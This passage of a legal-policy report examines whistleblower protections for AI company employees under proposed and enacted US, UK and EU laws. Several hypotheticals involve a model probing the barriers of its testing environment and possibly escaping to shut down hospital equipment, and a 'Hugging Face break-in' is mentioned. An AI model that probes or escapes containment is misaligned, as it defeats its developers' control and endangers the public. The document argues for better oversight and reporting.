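The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job and however small the company. It would protect a contract red-teamer in San Francisco, whom SB 53 leaves out, but not some other outside testers. Independent evaluation organizations often test a company's models under an unpaid partnership, as Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a set of amendments proposed by two nonprofits, AIWI and CARMA. If a researcher at one of these organizations discovered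 that the company had published only its flattering results, the bill wouldn't stop the company from retaliating against the researcher for reporting it, because an "employer" under the bill is someone who pays the whistleblower. The amendments would protect anyone who has access to a nonpublic AI system under a written agreement.

### "Failure to appropriately respond"

Gitau and colleagues want to delete this phrase and protect reports of a substantial and specific danger, as the law for federal employees does. They argue that the phrase makes the employee establish both that the danger exists and that the response was inadequate, which no comparable statute requires. Courts would need years to decide what "appropriately" means, and in the meantime a company could call almost anything it had done an appropriate response.

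Suppose an employee in case B reports that a chatbot feature endangers minors, and the company has already added a warning that teenagers dismiss with one tap. Under the federal employees' standard, a judge would ask whether the employee reasonably believed there was a substantial and specific danger. Under S. 1792, the company could also argue that the warning was adequate.

The extra burden is probably lighter than the critics suggest. The bill protects reports of conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" is an AI violation, and this standard applies to both the danger and the response. The employee wouldn't have to prove that the warning was inadequate, only that a sensible person with the same facts could think so. Few judges would find it unreasonable to doubt a warning like that one.

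The phrase causes more trouble when an employee is the first to notice a danger. An engineer might discover that a model can shut down hospital equipment, tell a manager the same day, and be fired the next. The company's lawyers could argue that the engineer had reported a danger but no failure to respond, since nobody else had known about it. The engineer could answer that building the model without checking for this ability was itself a failure. That argument might work, but the wording would still give the least certain protection to the earliest warnings, which are usually the most valuable.

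The best argument for keeping the phrase is that every advanced model poses some serious dangers, and a well-run company knows about many of them. If the danger alone were enough, an employee would be protected for giving an agency the company's own list of hazards, even if the company had dealt with every one. The phrase limits protection to reports about what the company did or didn't do, which is closer to what whistleblower laws have traditionally covered. It also gives managers a reason to take internal warnings seriously, because a good response makes a later report to the government less likely to qualify for protection.

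These are decent reasons to put a condition on reports to the government, but they don't apply to an employee who tells a manager. Congress could keep the phrase for outside reports and drop it for internal ones. An employee could then safely tell a manager about any substantial and specific danger, and go to an agency if the response seemed inadequate. New York's law is similar in that employees are normally expected to try to notify the employer before going to a public body. Deleting the phrase altogether would be simpler, though, and easier to explain to employees. Federal employees have had the simpler standard for decades, and courts have not interpreted it broadly.

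### Contracts and trade secrets

No contract or company policy could waive the rights in S. 1792. OpenAI's 2024 exit agreement made departing employees give up retaliation claims, but that waiver would not have blocked claims under this bill. The same clause bars agreements that would force an employee into private arbitration before going to court, so a company couldn't use one to keep the dispute out of open court.

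A company could still write NDAs that appear to forbid these reports. The bill would stop it from using them against a protected disclosure, but wouldn't punish it for writing them. Gitau and colleagues' proposal would make it illegal to use such contracts to discourage protected reports, as an SEC rule already does for reports of securities violations.

S. 1792 might also fail to protect reports that reveal trade secrets. The bill protects only a "lawful act," and the federal trade-secret immunity covers only reports of a suspected violation of law. The bill counts a poor response to a danger as an "AI violation" but doesn't make it illegal. If an employee gives an agency the design of a weak testing environment, the company could argue that the disclosure broke trade secret law and was therefore not a lawful act. A court might well reject this argument, because accepting it would defeat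 much of the bill's purpose. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the immunity to the reports that the bill protects.

Bullock and Arnold worry that too broad a law would let disgruntled employees pass technical secrets to competitors, but they think S. 1792 avoids this because it protects only reports to officials or within the company.

### What an employee would have to prove

An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue in federal court if the department hadn't made a final decision within 180 days. The complaint would follow the procedure and burdens of proof in a law that protects airline workers, which allows only 90 days to complain. The bill allows years to file a lawsuit, but because the complaint comes first, an employee who waits four months might lose the right to complain or sue.

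As under SB 53, the employee has to show only that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), an investor fraud case with the same test, the US Supreme Court held that the employee doesn't have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

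The test matters in disputes like the one over OpenAI's firing of a safety executive in January 2026. The executive had recently objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns, but OpenAI said it fired the executive for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which the executive denies.

If S. 1792 had been law, the executive would have had to show that the objections were protected reports. A specific warning that the product endangered children and that the planned safeguards wouldn't work would probably have qualified, but a disagreement about when to launch the product wouldn't have. The short time between the objections and the dismissal would then have been evidence that the objections contributed to it, especially if the people who made the decision knew about them.

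OpenAI would then have to prove its own account. It would have a strong case if the male employee had complained before the executive objected to the launch, and if the company had fired other managers for similar conduct. Its case would be much weaker if it had begun investigating the executive's conduct only after the objections.

Both accounts could also be partly true. Suppose a judge concludes that the objections contributed to the firing, but thinks it 60% likely that OpenAI would have fired the executive over the discrimination complaint alone. The executive would lose if required to prove that the firing would not have happened without the objections, but would win under the contributing-factor test, because 60% falls well short of the clear and convincing evidence OpenAI would need.

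Gitau and colleagues would also have the law presume retaliation whenever an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, unless the employer can rebut it. This would have helped the executive, but perhaps not by much, since punishment within a few weeks of a report is often already good evidence that the two are connected. The presumption would also give employees who expect to be fired for poor work a reason to file a report first.

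### Double back pay and lost equity

Under the U.S. Senate bill, an employee who wins their case would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees. Doubling the lost pay may be less generous than it seems, because much of what AI companies pay their staff isn't salary. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put the median total pay of an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity.

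Suppose an engineer who earns $300,000 a year and has $2 million in vested equity reports a danger, and the company fires the engineer and cancels the equity. A year later the engineer wins the case and gets the job back, but has lost $2.3 million in pay and equity. Double back pay comes to $600,000, so if the court awarded nothing for the equity, the engineer would still be $1.7 million worse off.

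The bill allows compensatory damages on top of back pay. If the court added $2 million for the equity, the award would come to $2.6 million, $300,000 more than the engineer had lost. The company would dispute the $2 million, because its shares might have no market price. Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably lets employees recover vested equity, but they note that courts have called such damages inherently speculative. The court might avoid having to value the equity by ordering the company to give it back, since the bill also allows "any other appropriate remedy."

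The law on unvested equity is less settled. If another $250,000 in equity would have vested during the year the engineer was out of work, the engineer could get $500,000 for it as double back pay, $250,000 as ordinary damages, or nothing. Gitau and colleagues cite *Shah v. Skillz*, in which a court held that stock options aren't wages. They would amend the bill so that back pay expressly includes "equity or equity-like compensation."

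That amendment might still not help someone excluded from a tender offer, since that person hasn't lost any pay. A judge could read S. 1792 to cover the exclusion, because the bill forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment." Sayidali and colleagues suggest adding one sentence that makes equity clawbacks an express form of retaliation. That sentence should also name exclusion from tender offers, because OpenAI threatened both.

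Even full compensation may not deter a rich company. Gitau and colleagues point out that a $600,000 payout means little to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation. They propose a fine of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for each violation, which would be up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. A board would take a fine that large seriously, but it might also make the company afraid to dismiss anyone who had ever filed a report.

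They would also forbid retaliation through an employee's immigration status. Many AI researchers are in the United States on visas that depend on their employer's sponsorship. If one of them has to leave the country after being fired, an order to reinstate them two years later may come too late. The amendment would let such employees stay and work while their complaint is pending.

### The defense bill and the Great American AI Act

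In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. Sayidali and colleagues think this gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote, since Congress treats the defense bill as one it must pass. But senators propose hundreds of amendments to it every year, and most don't make it into the final law.

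The same month, Representatives Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of a much larger bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Its section 113 copies most of S. 1792, including double back pay and the ban on waivers. The official summary, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, describes the section as protecting people who report "a violation of federal AI law." An employee who read only the summary would conclude that the draft doesn't cover dangerous practices that are legal.

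The text is broader than the summary. Its definition of an AI violation no longer includes the second part and covers only violations of federal law. But section 113 also protects "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the statute that protects federal employees, one of which covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. If the cross-reference is effective, an engineer at an AI company could report a danger that breaks no law without having to show that the company had failed to respond to it.

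A company could argue that the cross-reference doesn't work, because the federal paragraphs describe disclosures by government employees. But section 113 is about AI companies and other employers in commerce, so that reading would give the cross-reference almost no effect, and courts try to avoid such readings. The engineer probably has the better argument, but Congress could avoid the dispute by putting the danger standard in the definition.

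If the engineer is right, the U.S. House draft would protect more than S. 1792 in some ways and less in others. The federal paragraphs cover gross mismanagement and violations of any law, which should include state AI laws. But the draft leaves out security vulnerabilities, and the federal paragraphs don't mention danger to national security, so someone who thinks a foreign government could steal a model would have to explain how the theft would endanger public health or safety.

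The draft would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The whistleblower section has no expiry date.

### The FRONTIER Act and state laws

On July 23, 2026, Obernolte introduced H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), with five cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill is a stand-alone measure drawn from the June draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It keeps the draft's rules on safety frameworks, audits and incident reports but drops the whistleblower section. It would let any member of the public report an AI incident confidentially to the Commerce Department, but it wouldn't stop a company from firing an employee who did so.

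The omission is odd, since Obernolte had also introduced the House version of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The sponsors may have kept labor law out of the bill so that fewer committees would have to consider it, but that is a guess.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting, and disclosure of catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and Illinois's SB 315 as targets of this restriction.

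SB 53's ban on retaliation would probably survive the FRONTIER Act, because it concerns how a company treats its employees, not what the company discloses. The older state whistleblower laws are even more likely to survive, because the bill expressly preserves generally applicable laws. But California Labor Code section 1102.5 protects employees who report suspected violations of law, and the bill could remove several of the state duties that an AI company might violate.

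Federal duties would replace some of the state duties. The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, as SB 53 does, and section 1102.5 covers reports of federal violations. An employee in California who reports that the company skipped a promised test would be reporting a federal violation instead of a state one.

Some employees would be better off under the U.S. House of Representatives bill than under SB 53. Under SB 53, a developer usually doesn't have to report a model's escape if nobody is hurt. Under the House bill, any loss of control of a frontier model would count as a critical safety incident, and the developer would have to report it within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. An employee who knew that the company had concealed an escape would then have a clear violation to report.

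At first, a developer might be able to ignore its own framework without violating federal or California law. Developers would have at least a year after the bill became law to adopt the federal framework, but the limit on state laws has no such delay. California could argue that its duties aren't "new" because SB 53 came first, but the summary's mention of SB 53 weakens that argument. It could argue more persuasively that the FRONTIER Act doesn't affect the duty to follow a framework, because that duty is different from the duty to disclose one.

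Employees would also probably lose some protection for reporting lies. The FRONTIER Act forbids only knowing misstatements in the report that a developer publishes with a new model, but SB 53's ban also covers what a company tells journalists. If the FRONTIER Act displaced that ban, an employee who reported that the company had told journalists something false would have to argue that the statement had deceived investors or customers.

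The two bills would work much better together. S. 1792 would protect reports of any federal violation related to AI, so an employee in any state could report a breach of the FRONTIER Act with protection. If Congress passed only the FRONTIER Act, employees in states without a general whistleblower law might have no clear protection for reporting that their company broke the new federal rules.

In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add language on AI containment in response to the Hugging Face break-in (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Depending on its wording, a containment rule could help the employee in case A more than a whistleblower section would. If federal law required testing environments to be strong enough to contain the models inside them, weak barriers would be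 a violation, and both section 1102.5 and the trade-secret immunity could cover a Californian who reported them confidentially to a government official.

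## Who can an AI employee report a danger to?

Whistleblower laws usually protect a report only if it goes to a recipient named in the law. SB 53 protects a covered employee who tells California's attorney general about a catastrophic risk, but not one who tells a reporter the same thing. Lawmakers keep the list of recipients short because they want the information to reach someone who can fix the problem without spreading further than necessary. This works well when a dangerous practice is illegal, because an agency normally enforces the law it breaks. An inspector who finds a faulty aircraft part can tell the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground the plane.

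If a dangerous practice breaks no law, there may be no agency responsible for it. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene without a violation, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The FTC and the SEC can demand documents, but mainly to investigate deception and other unlawful business conduct. The law can therefore protect an employee for reporting a danger that no agency has the power to act on.

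The table compares the main US recipients of a report about a danger that breaks no law.

| Recipient | Does the law protect the report? | Can the recipient demand documents? | Technical staff | Can the recipient act without a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers and boards | In California, only from covered employees about catastrophic risks; more widely in Illinois and New York | Yes, inside their own company | Yes | Yes |
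| California's attorney general | Only from covered employees about catastrophic risks | Yes, by subpoena | Limited | Mostly by asking, warning or passing the report on |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | No | Not under SB 53 | Limited | Only by passing the report on |
| Illinois's attorney general | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Yes, for suspected violations | Unclear | Much as in California |
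| Illinois's emergency agency | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Unclear | Used to other hazards | Unclear |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Probably, from California's covered employees | No | Yes, but depleted | Only by advising |
| Congress | Unclear in California | Yes, through committees | Few | Yes, through hearings and new laws |

### Managers and boards

An employee can report a dangerous test to a manager, who can postpone it the same day without a subpoena or court order and ask the engineers who designed it what might go wrong. If the manager is the problem, the employee can report to the board, which can overrule the manager. But directors may see anonymous reports only once a quarter, so a warning about next week's test may reach them after the test is over.

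The law also doesn't specify who must run the anonymous channel. LawAI points out that a company could assign it to its in-house lawyers, who owe their duty to the company, not the employee. LawAI adds that nothing expressly forbids the company from trying to identify who sent a report.

### State and federal officials

Luskin finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" in SB 53 means California's or the federal one. It almost certainly means California's, because the same law requires the attorney general to send the state legislature a yearly summary of covered employees' reports. The answer makes little difference, because the law also lists a "federal authority" as a recipient, and the US attorney general would count as one.

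Illinois's emergency management and homeland security agency will administer SB 315, and the attorney general will enforce it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Covered employees can report to either office or call the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. The emergency agency already oversees radiation safety, so its staff have experience with technical hazards, though perhaps not with AI models. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, so the agency should be able to compare employees' warnings with companies' reports. California protects warnings about lawful dangers only if employees send them to an office other than the one that collects incident reports.

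The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, probably has the most relevant expertise of any US agency. It tests models with developers' cooperation, but it isn't a regulator. *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, summarizes a proposal that would have established CAISI in law and had it write voluntary guidelines and standards. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes CAISI as sidelined and under-resourced, and cites the recent departures of Chris Fall and Paul Christiano. An employee who sent CAISI a test log might reach someone who understood it, but that person could only ask the company to postpone the test.

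A congressional committee can subpoena documents and witnesses without alleging a violation, because it can investigate whether a new law is needed. But it has few technical specialists and can't order a company to stop a test. Individual members can't issue subpoenas, so a sympathetic member of the minority party may be able to do little more than write letters.

Neither LawAI nor Luskin is sure that a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority" under SB 53. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would settle this by protecting reports to any member or committee. Until it passes, a covered employee in California who wants Congress to know about a danger that breaks no law would be safer telling the attorney general, who may forward the report to the federal government.

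### How a case A report could stall in California

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco has a log showing that a model probed the barriers of its testing environment, and the company plans to test a stronger model in the same environment in ten days. The engineer wants to tell the attorney general.

The engineer first has to work out whether SB 53 covers the report. The attorney general may read it either way, but SB 53 won't stop the company from firing an engineer who isn't a covered employee, or who can reasonably foresee nothing worse than another break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

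The engineer then calls the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. According to FindLaw's text of Labor Code section 1102.7, the hotline is for reports of possible violations of law and breaches of a company's duties to its shareholders, investors or employees. SB 53 lets covered employees use it to report dangers too, but the attorney general must still refer calls to "the appropriate government authority." The state labor commissioner handles unpaid wages, but it is hard to say which authority would handle a weak testing environment. The attorney general could send the report to the Office of Emergency Services, the governor or the legislature, and each might reasonably assume that another was dealing with it.

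If the attorney general's office keeps the case, someone there has to decide whether the log shows a real danger. LawAI argues that this requires access to specialized expertise. The office could hire a consultant, but many of the people who know most about containing models work for AI companies.

The office would also want the company's records, and the attorney general can subpoena them without proof of a violation. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the US Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate just to make sure nobody is breaking the law, and California courts have followed the same principle. The attorney general could demand records to check whether the company is following its published safety framework. But if the company asks for more time or challenges the subpoena in court, the ten days will soon be over.

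The attorney general would have to persuade a judge to stop the test. That is realistic if the company has broken its framework or made a false statement about it. Otherwise the state would need a legal theory such as public nuisance, which it is now trying out against OpenAI. Even without one, the attorney general can write to the company, and a company that ignored the letter and then had an accident would look reckless in any later lawsuit.

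The engineer may not hear what the state does with the report, because SB 53 requires monthly updates from the company's internal channel but none from the attorney general. The engineer would then struggle to tell whether the state was investigating or had put the report aside, and whether to report the danger to someone else.

Confidentiality is limited too. Section 1102.7 requires officials to keep the caller's identity confidential, but only during the "initial review" of a call, so LawAI isn't quite right that the law has no confidentiality requirement for reports to the attorney general. The risk of being identified is greatest later, when investigators start asking the company about a log that only a few people have seen.

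The engineer can improve the odds by giving the date of the test and quoting any sentence in the framework that the testing environment contradicts. The state may already hold useful evidence, because large developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. If the latest summary describes this environment as secure, the log may show that the company made a false statement to the state.

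### California's public incident channel

Anyone can report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Members of the public can report confidentially, according to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the Cal OES web page for its online portal. Under the California Legislature's text of SB 53, a report includes the date of the incident, a short description, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The office must review reports from developers but isn't required to review those from the public. The law has no separate category for employees.

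The public won't see these reports, because the state can't release them in response to records requests (CalMatters, 2025). The state can share them with the governor and legislators, though information that companies call trade secrets may be removed. From 2027, the office will publish only anonymous, combined information about incidents.

Confidentiality doesn't stop an employer from firing an employee it suspects of making a report. Section 1102.5 prohibits the firing if the company has missed its 15-day deadline for reporting the incident. If the company reported it on time, or still has time to because it is only the tenth day, there may be no violation for the employee to report. The employee may not know whether the company met the deadline, but an email from a manager saying "we are not reporting this" should be reason enough to suspect that it didn't.

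The channel is least useful for warnings. Before the model escapes in case A, the engineer has no incident date to enter. The office also isn't on SB 53's list of recipients for reports of catastrophic risk, so even a covered employee who warns it about a lawful danger lacks the protection they would have if they warned the attorney general. California could extend that protection by adding the office to the list.

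### What the FRONTIER Act would create

The FRONTIER Act, still pending in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would run the bill's confidential incident channel. This official could choose whether to review reports from the public, as in California. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the reports. Only large developers could use a separate channel for reports of catastrophic risk, so an employee with an early warning would again have no obvious place to send it.

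The bill would, however, let the Secretary of Commerce stop a dangerous test that breaks no law. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk." According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding of danger. The company could demand an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day, and willful ones would be crimes.

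In case A, the Secretary could allow the test on the condition that the company first disconnect the environment from the internet. But the Secretary would have to find a present or impending risk of harm on the same scale as in SB 53, and one employee's log might not be enough evidence.

The employee might do better to tell one of the outside organizations that the largest developers would have to hire to assess their safety measures. These organizations would have access to the company's staff and unredacted records, and would have to notify the Secretary within 72 hours of concluding that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Telling them might be the fastest way to get an emergency order, but the bill wouldn't protect an employee who spoke frankly to them.

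The new office might also be weak. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates the Under Secretary's position in a single line of its definitions and authorizes no general funding or special power to hire experts. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI for three years and let it pay technical experts above the usual federal scale. Congress could still add money and staff, but an office that had to write several sets of regulations within 180 days might have little time for one employee's warning.

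### Journalists and the public

US AI laws largely don't protect disclosures to the press. SB 53 doesn't protect them even when the danger is imminent, and neither New York's general whistleblower law nor the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act covers them. Federal employees have the clearest protection.

In 2003 the Transportation Security Administration briefed its air marshals on a possible hijacking plot, then canceled some of their overnight missions to save money. One marshal, Robert MacLean, complained to a supervisor and an inspector general's office, but neither helped, and he then told a reporter. After the story drew criticism from Congress, the agency reversed its decision within a day. It later fired him. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that no statute specifically prohibited his disclosure, so federal whistleblower law could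 protect it. An engineer at an AI company who told a reporter about a similar danger would have no equivalent protection.

Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure if officials or managers had failed to act within a reasonable time, if the employee reasonably believed the danger was serious and imminent, or if reporting elsewhere would be futile or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. Classified information would stay excluded. They acknowledge that no US law lets private employees go straight to the public in this way, though some other countries do. They present their proposal as an alternative to heavier regulation, arguing that companies could innovate freely if insiders could raise the alarm quickly.

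The case for going public is strongest for dangers that break no law. If the attorney general can't act on a report, filing it achieves little, and public pressure may be the only thing that can change the company's mind, as it did with OpenAI's exit agreements.

There are good reasons to prefer officials, though. They can check a claim before it becomes public, while a newspaper can't fully undo the effects of publishing a mistaken story. Public disclosure can also cause the harm it warns about. A hijacker who read about the canceled missions could have learned which flights had no marshals, and LawAI warns that publishing details of a model's dangerous abilities could help others reproduce them. LawAI suggests that a formal government channel would ease companies' worries about trade secrets, especially if the law protected only reports made through that channel. In its comment on California's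 draft AI policy report, it adds that handling disclosures properly may matter even more than protecting the people who make them.

This argument depends on having an official who can act. If Congress created a well-staffed office with emergency powers, most employees would have little reason to call a reporter. Until then, a limited right to go public seems justified, but the exception for likely retaliation is too broad. Almost any whistleblower can reasonably fear retaliation, so most of them could skip the official channels. A better law would set a fixed waiting period, waive it for imminent danger, and protect only the details the public needs to understand the warning. The engineer in case A could then tell a reporter that the barriers were weak, but not how to get through them.

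### Independent advice

An employee who isn't ready to report can still ask for help. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), one of the nonprofits behind Gitau and colleagues' proposals, connects AI company insiders with specialized lawyers, often for free, and offers grants for insiders' defense. It also runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders put questions anonymously to independent experts they help choose. Insiders are supposed to ask without revealing confidential information.

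In case A, the engineer might ask the expert whether a testing environment with a certain kind of network connection could contain a model that is good at hacking. If the expert thinks the environment could contain it, the engineer may have avoided a needless dispute with the company. If the expert shares the concern, the engineer has better evidence that the belief is reasonable, although using that evidence in court would mean revealing the consultation.

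But the expert can't see the log, so the answer may depend on details the engineer has to leave out. Showing the log would be risky because neither the federal trade-secret immunity nor any US AI whistleblower law covers disclosures to an advice service. The engineer should therefore talk to a lawyer first, since those conversations are normally privileged and the lawyer may be able to hire a technical expert under the same privilege.

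An advice service also can't demand records, stop a test or prevent a company from firing anyone. Its grants can help pay for a lawsuit, but they are unlikely to replace millions of dollars in lost equity. AIWI also campaigns for stronger whistleblower laws, so an employee may want a second opinion on whether to speak out. A lawyer who takes the case has to put the employee's interests ahead of any campaign, even if that means advising them to stay silent.

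## How do UK and EU laws treat disclosures of AI dangers?

UK law protects workers who report a danger to someone's health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. EU law protects workers only when they report breaches of EU law, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to reduce serious risks, so failing to reduce such a risk can itself be a breach. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there and in the EU, so these laws cover many of the people who build frontier models.

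### Reporting a danger in the UK

The UK's whistleblower rules are in Part IVA of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*. Under section 43B, a disclosure qualifies for protection if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of problem. These include failure to comply with a legal obligation and danger to the health or safety of "any individual," whether the danger is past, present or only "likely." Deliberately concealing information about any of these problems also counts.

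A worker can therefore report a danger without finding a law against it. Because the danger can be to "any individual," there is no threshold like SB 53's 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger can also be abroad, so an engineer in London can report a test that colleagues are running in San Francisco. The rules cover agency workers and many contractors, including most red-teamers who work under the company's direction. They don't protect anyone who commits a crime by making the disclosure, so someone who reveals classified test results could be excluded.

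The word "likely" in section 43B could cause trouble for AI employees. In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), an appeal tribunal interpreted it, in the part about legal obligations, to mean more probable than not, and few AI employees could say that about a disaster. But the health and safety wording requires that someone is likely to be endangered, not that anyone is likely to be hurt. Worn brakes endanger a cyclist even if they will probably last the journey. By the same reasoning, a one-in-twenty chance that a model escapes and shuts down hospital equipment endangers the patients, though no tribunal seems to have decided a case like this.

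The worker also has to disclose information, not just make an accusation. In *Cavendish Munro v Geduld* (2009), the appeal tribunal explained that saying a hospital's wards haven't been cleaned for two weeks, for example, discloses information, but saying only that the hospital is ignoring health and safety rules does not. Later courts have softened the distinction, but an employee of an AI company is still safer describing the specific flaw.

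The public-interest test is easier to pass. Parliament added it in 2013, mainly to exclude private disputes about a worker's own contract. In *Chesterton Global v Nurmohamed* (2017), the Court of Appeal protected an estate agent who had complained that his employer was manipulating its accounts to reduce the commissions of about 100 managers, even though he was one of them and was mostly worried about himself. If that complaint was in the public interest, a warning about a dangerous model almost certainly is. A worker who acts out of spite can also qualify, but a tribunal can then reduce the compensation by up to 25%.

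### Telling a manager, a regulator or a newspaper

A worker who tells their employer or a lawyer doesn't have to meet any further conditions. To be protected for telling a regulator, the worker must reasonably believe that the allegation is substantially true and falls within the regulator's responsibilities. The regulator must also be a "prescribed person," meaning the government has designated it to receive such reports.

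As of November 2025, the UK government's list of prescribed persons, *Whistleblowing*, does not appear to include anyone responsible for frontier AI. Nor does it appear to include the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. Workers can also tell their member of Parliament, but MPs are designated only for subjects that belong to another body on the list.

An employee of an AI company therefore has to present the danger as something an existing regulator covers. The Health and Safety Executive accepts reports about risks to the public from people's work, but only in the industries it regulates. Local councils enforce health and safety law in most offices, so an engineer at Google DeepMind's headquarters may have to tell Camden Council about a risk that a model might escape.

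The council might be able to enforce section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to avoid exposing the public to health and safety risks, so far as is reasonably practicable. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), the Court of Appeal upheld the museum's conviction over cooling towers that might have released the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease. The prosecution didn't have to prove that any bacteria had reached the public, because the possibility of danger was enough. A testing environment that might release a dangerous model seems fairly similar. Still, a council inspector seems unlikely to bring the first such case against an AI company.

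The UK government could designate a better recipient for disclosures without passing a new act. The SIA, which regulates private security, described secondary legislation that would make it a prescribed person from June 2, 2026. A similar order could add the AI Security Institute, whose staff would understand a test log, but the institute couldn't order a company to stop the test. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the UK's approach to AI, including protection for whistleblowers, a power to stop dangerous activity, and statutory access to models.

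Workers can also be protected for telling a newspaper, which no US law gives private-sector AI employees. They must reasonably believe that the allegation is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must be behaving reasonably in all the circumstances. Unless the problem is exceptionally serious, they must also be in one of these situations:

- They have already told their employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing.
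- They reasonably believe that their employer will punish them for telling either one.
- No prescribed person covers the problem, and they reasonably believe that the employer would probably conceal or destroy the evidence if they reported it internally.

The lack of an AI regulator makes it easier to go to the press in the last of these situations. The law doesn't define "exceptionally serious," and UK government guidance leaves its meaning to tribunals and courts.

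Suppose the engineer in case A tells a manager on Monday that a testing environment is too weak to contain a model, and the manager replies on Wednesday that the test will go ahead on Friday. If the engineer tells a reporter on Thursday that the barriers are weak and that an escape could endanger hospital patients, the disclosure has a good chance of protection. Handing over the full log would be harder to defend, because the engineer could have given the warning without it. Tribunals consider how serious the problem is, whether it is likely to happen, and who received the information.

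### UK contracts and the 2025 Act

Section 43J makes any agreement between a worker and employer void "in so far as it purports to preclude" a protected disclosure. If a London employee had signed OpenAI's 2024 exit agreement, neither its NDA nor its nondisparagement clause could have stopped them from telling a prescribed person about a danger or, in the right circumstances, a newspaper. California's Silenced No More Act would have helped only if the conduct was unlawful.

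But section 43J leaves the rest of the agreement in force. A former employee who says only that they have lost faith in the company's leaders isn't disclosing information about a danger, so a nondisparagement clause can still forbid the remark. The section also applies only to agreements with the employer. A London employee may work for a UK subsidiary but hold equity under an agreement with its US parent, and the parent could argue that section 43J doesn't apply to that agreement.

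That argument wouldn't necessarily let the company use the equity as a punishment. Workers have a separate right not to suffer any "detriment" for making a protected disclosure. In *Woodward v Abbey National* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that this right continues after the job ends. Exclusion from a tender offer looks like a detriment, because a former employee who can't sell their equity can lose a great deal of money. They would still have to show that the employer, or someone acting for it, was responsible for the exclusion.

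The Employment Rights Act 2025 goes further, but only for harassment and discrimination. According to the UK government's factsheet *Non-Disclosure Agreements*, the act will void an NDA if it stops a worker from speaking out about either one, or about how the employer responded. The rule also covers nondisparagement clauses, according to the government's consultation on it. CMS's *Discrimination and harassment changes* gives 2027 as the expected start date, and the rule won't apply to older agreements. The government also plans to let workers agree to confidentiality under certain conditions. Since April 6, 2026, sexual harassment has been a separate item on the list of problems that workers can report with protection.

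Once the rule takes effect, an employee of an AI company in London who was harassed will generally be able to tell a newspaper, despite any NDA. An employee who discovers that a model can shut down hospital equipment, however, will still have to satisfy a tribunal that telling the newspaper was reasonable. According to the factsheet, the new rule won't affect legitimate NDAs that protect commercially sensitive information, and most companies would describe test results as commercially sensitive.

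### Reporting a breach in the EU

The EU Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, such as product safety, consumer protection and data protection. It covers contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former workers. People who report must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that it concerns a breach the Directive covers.

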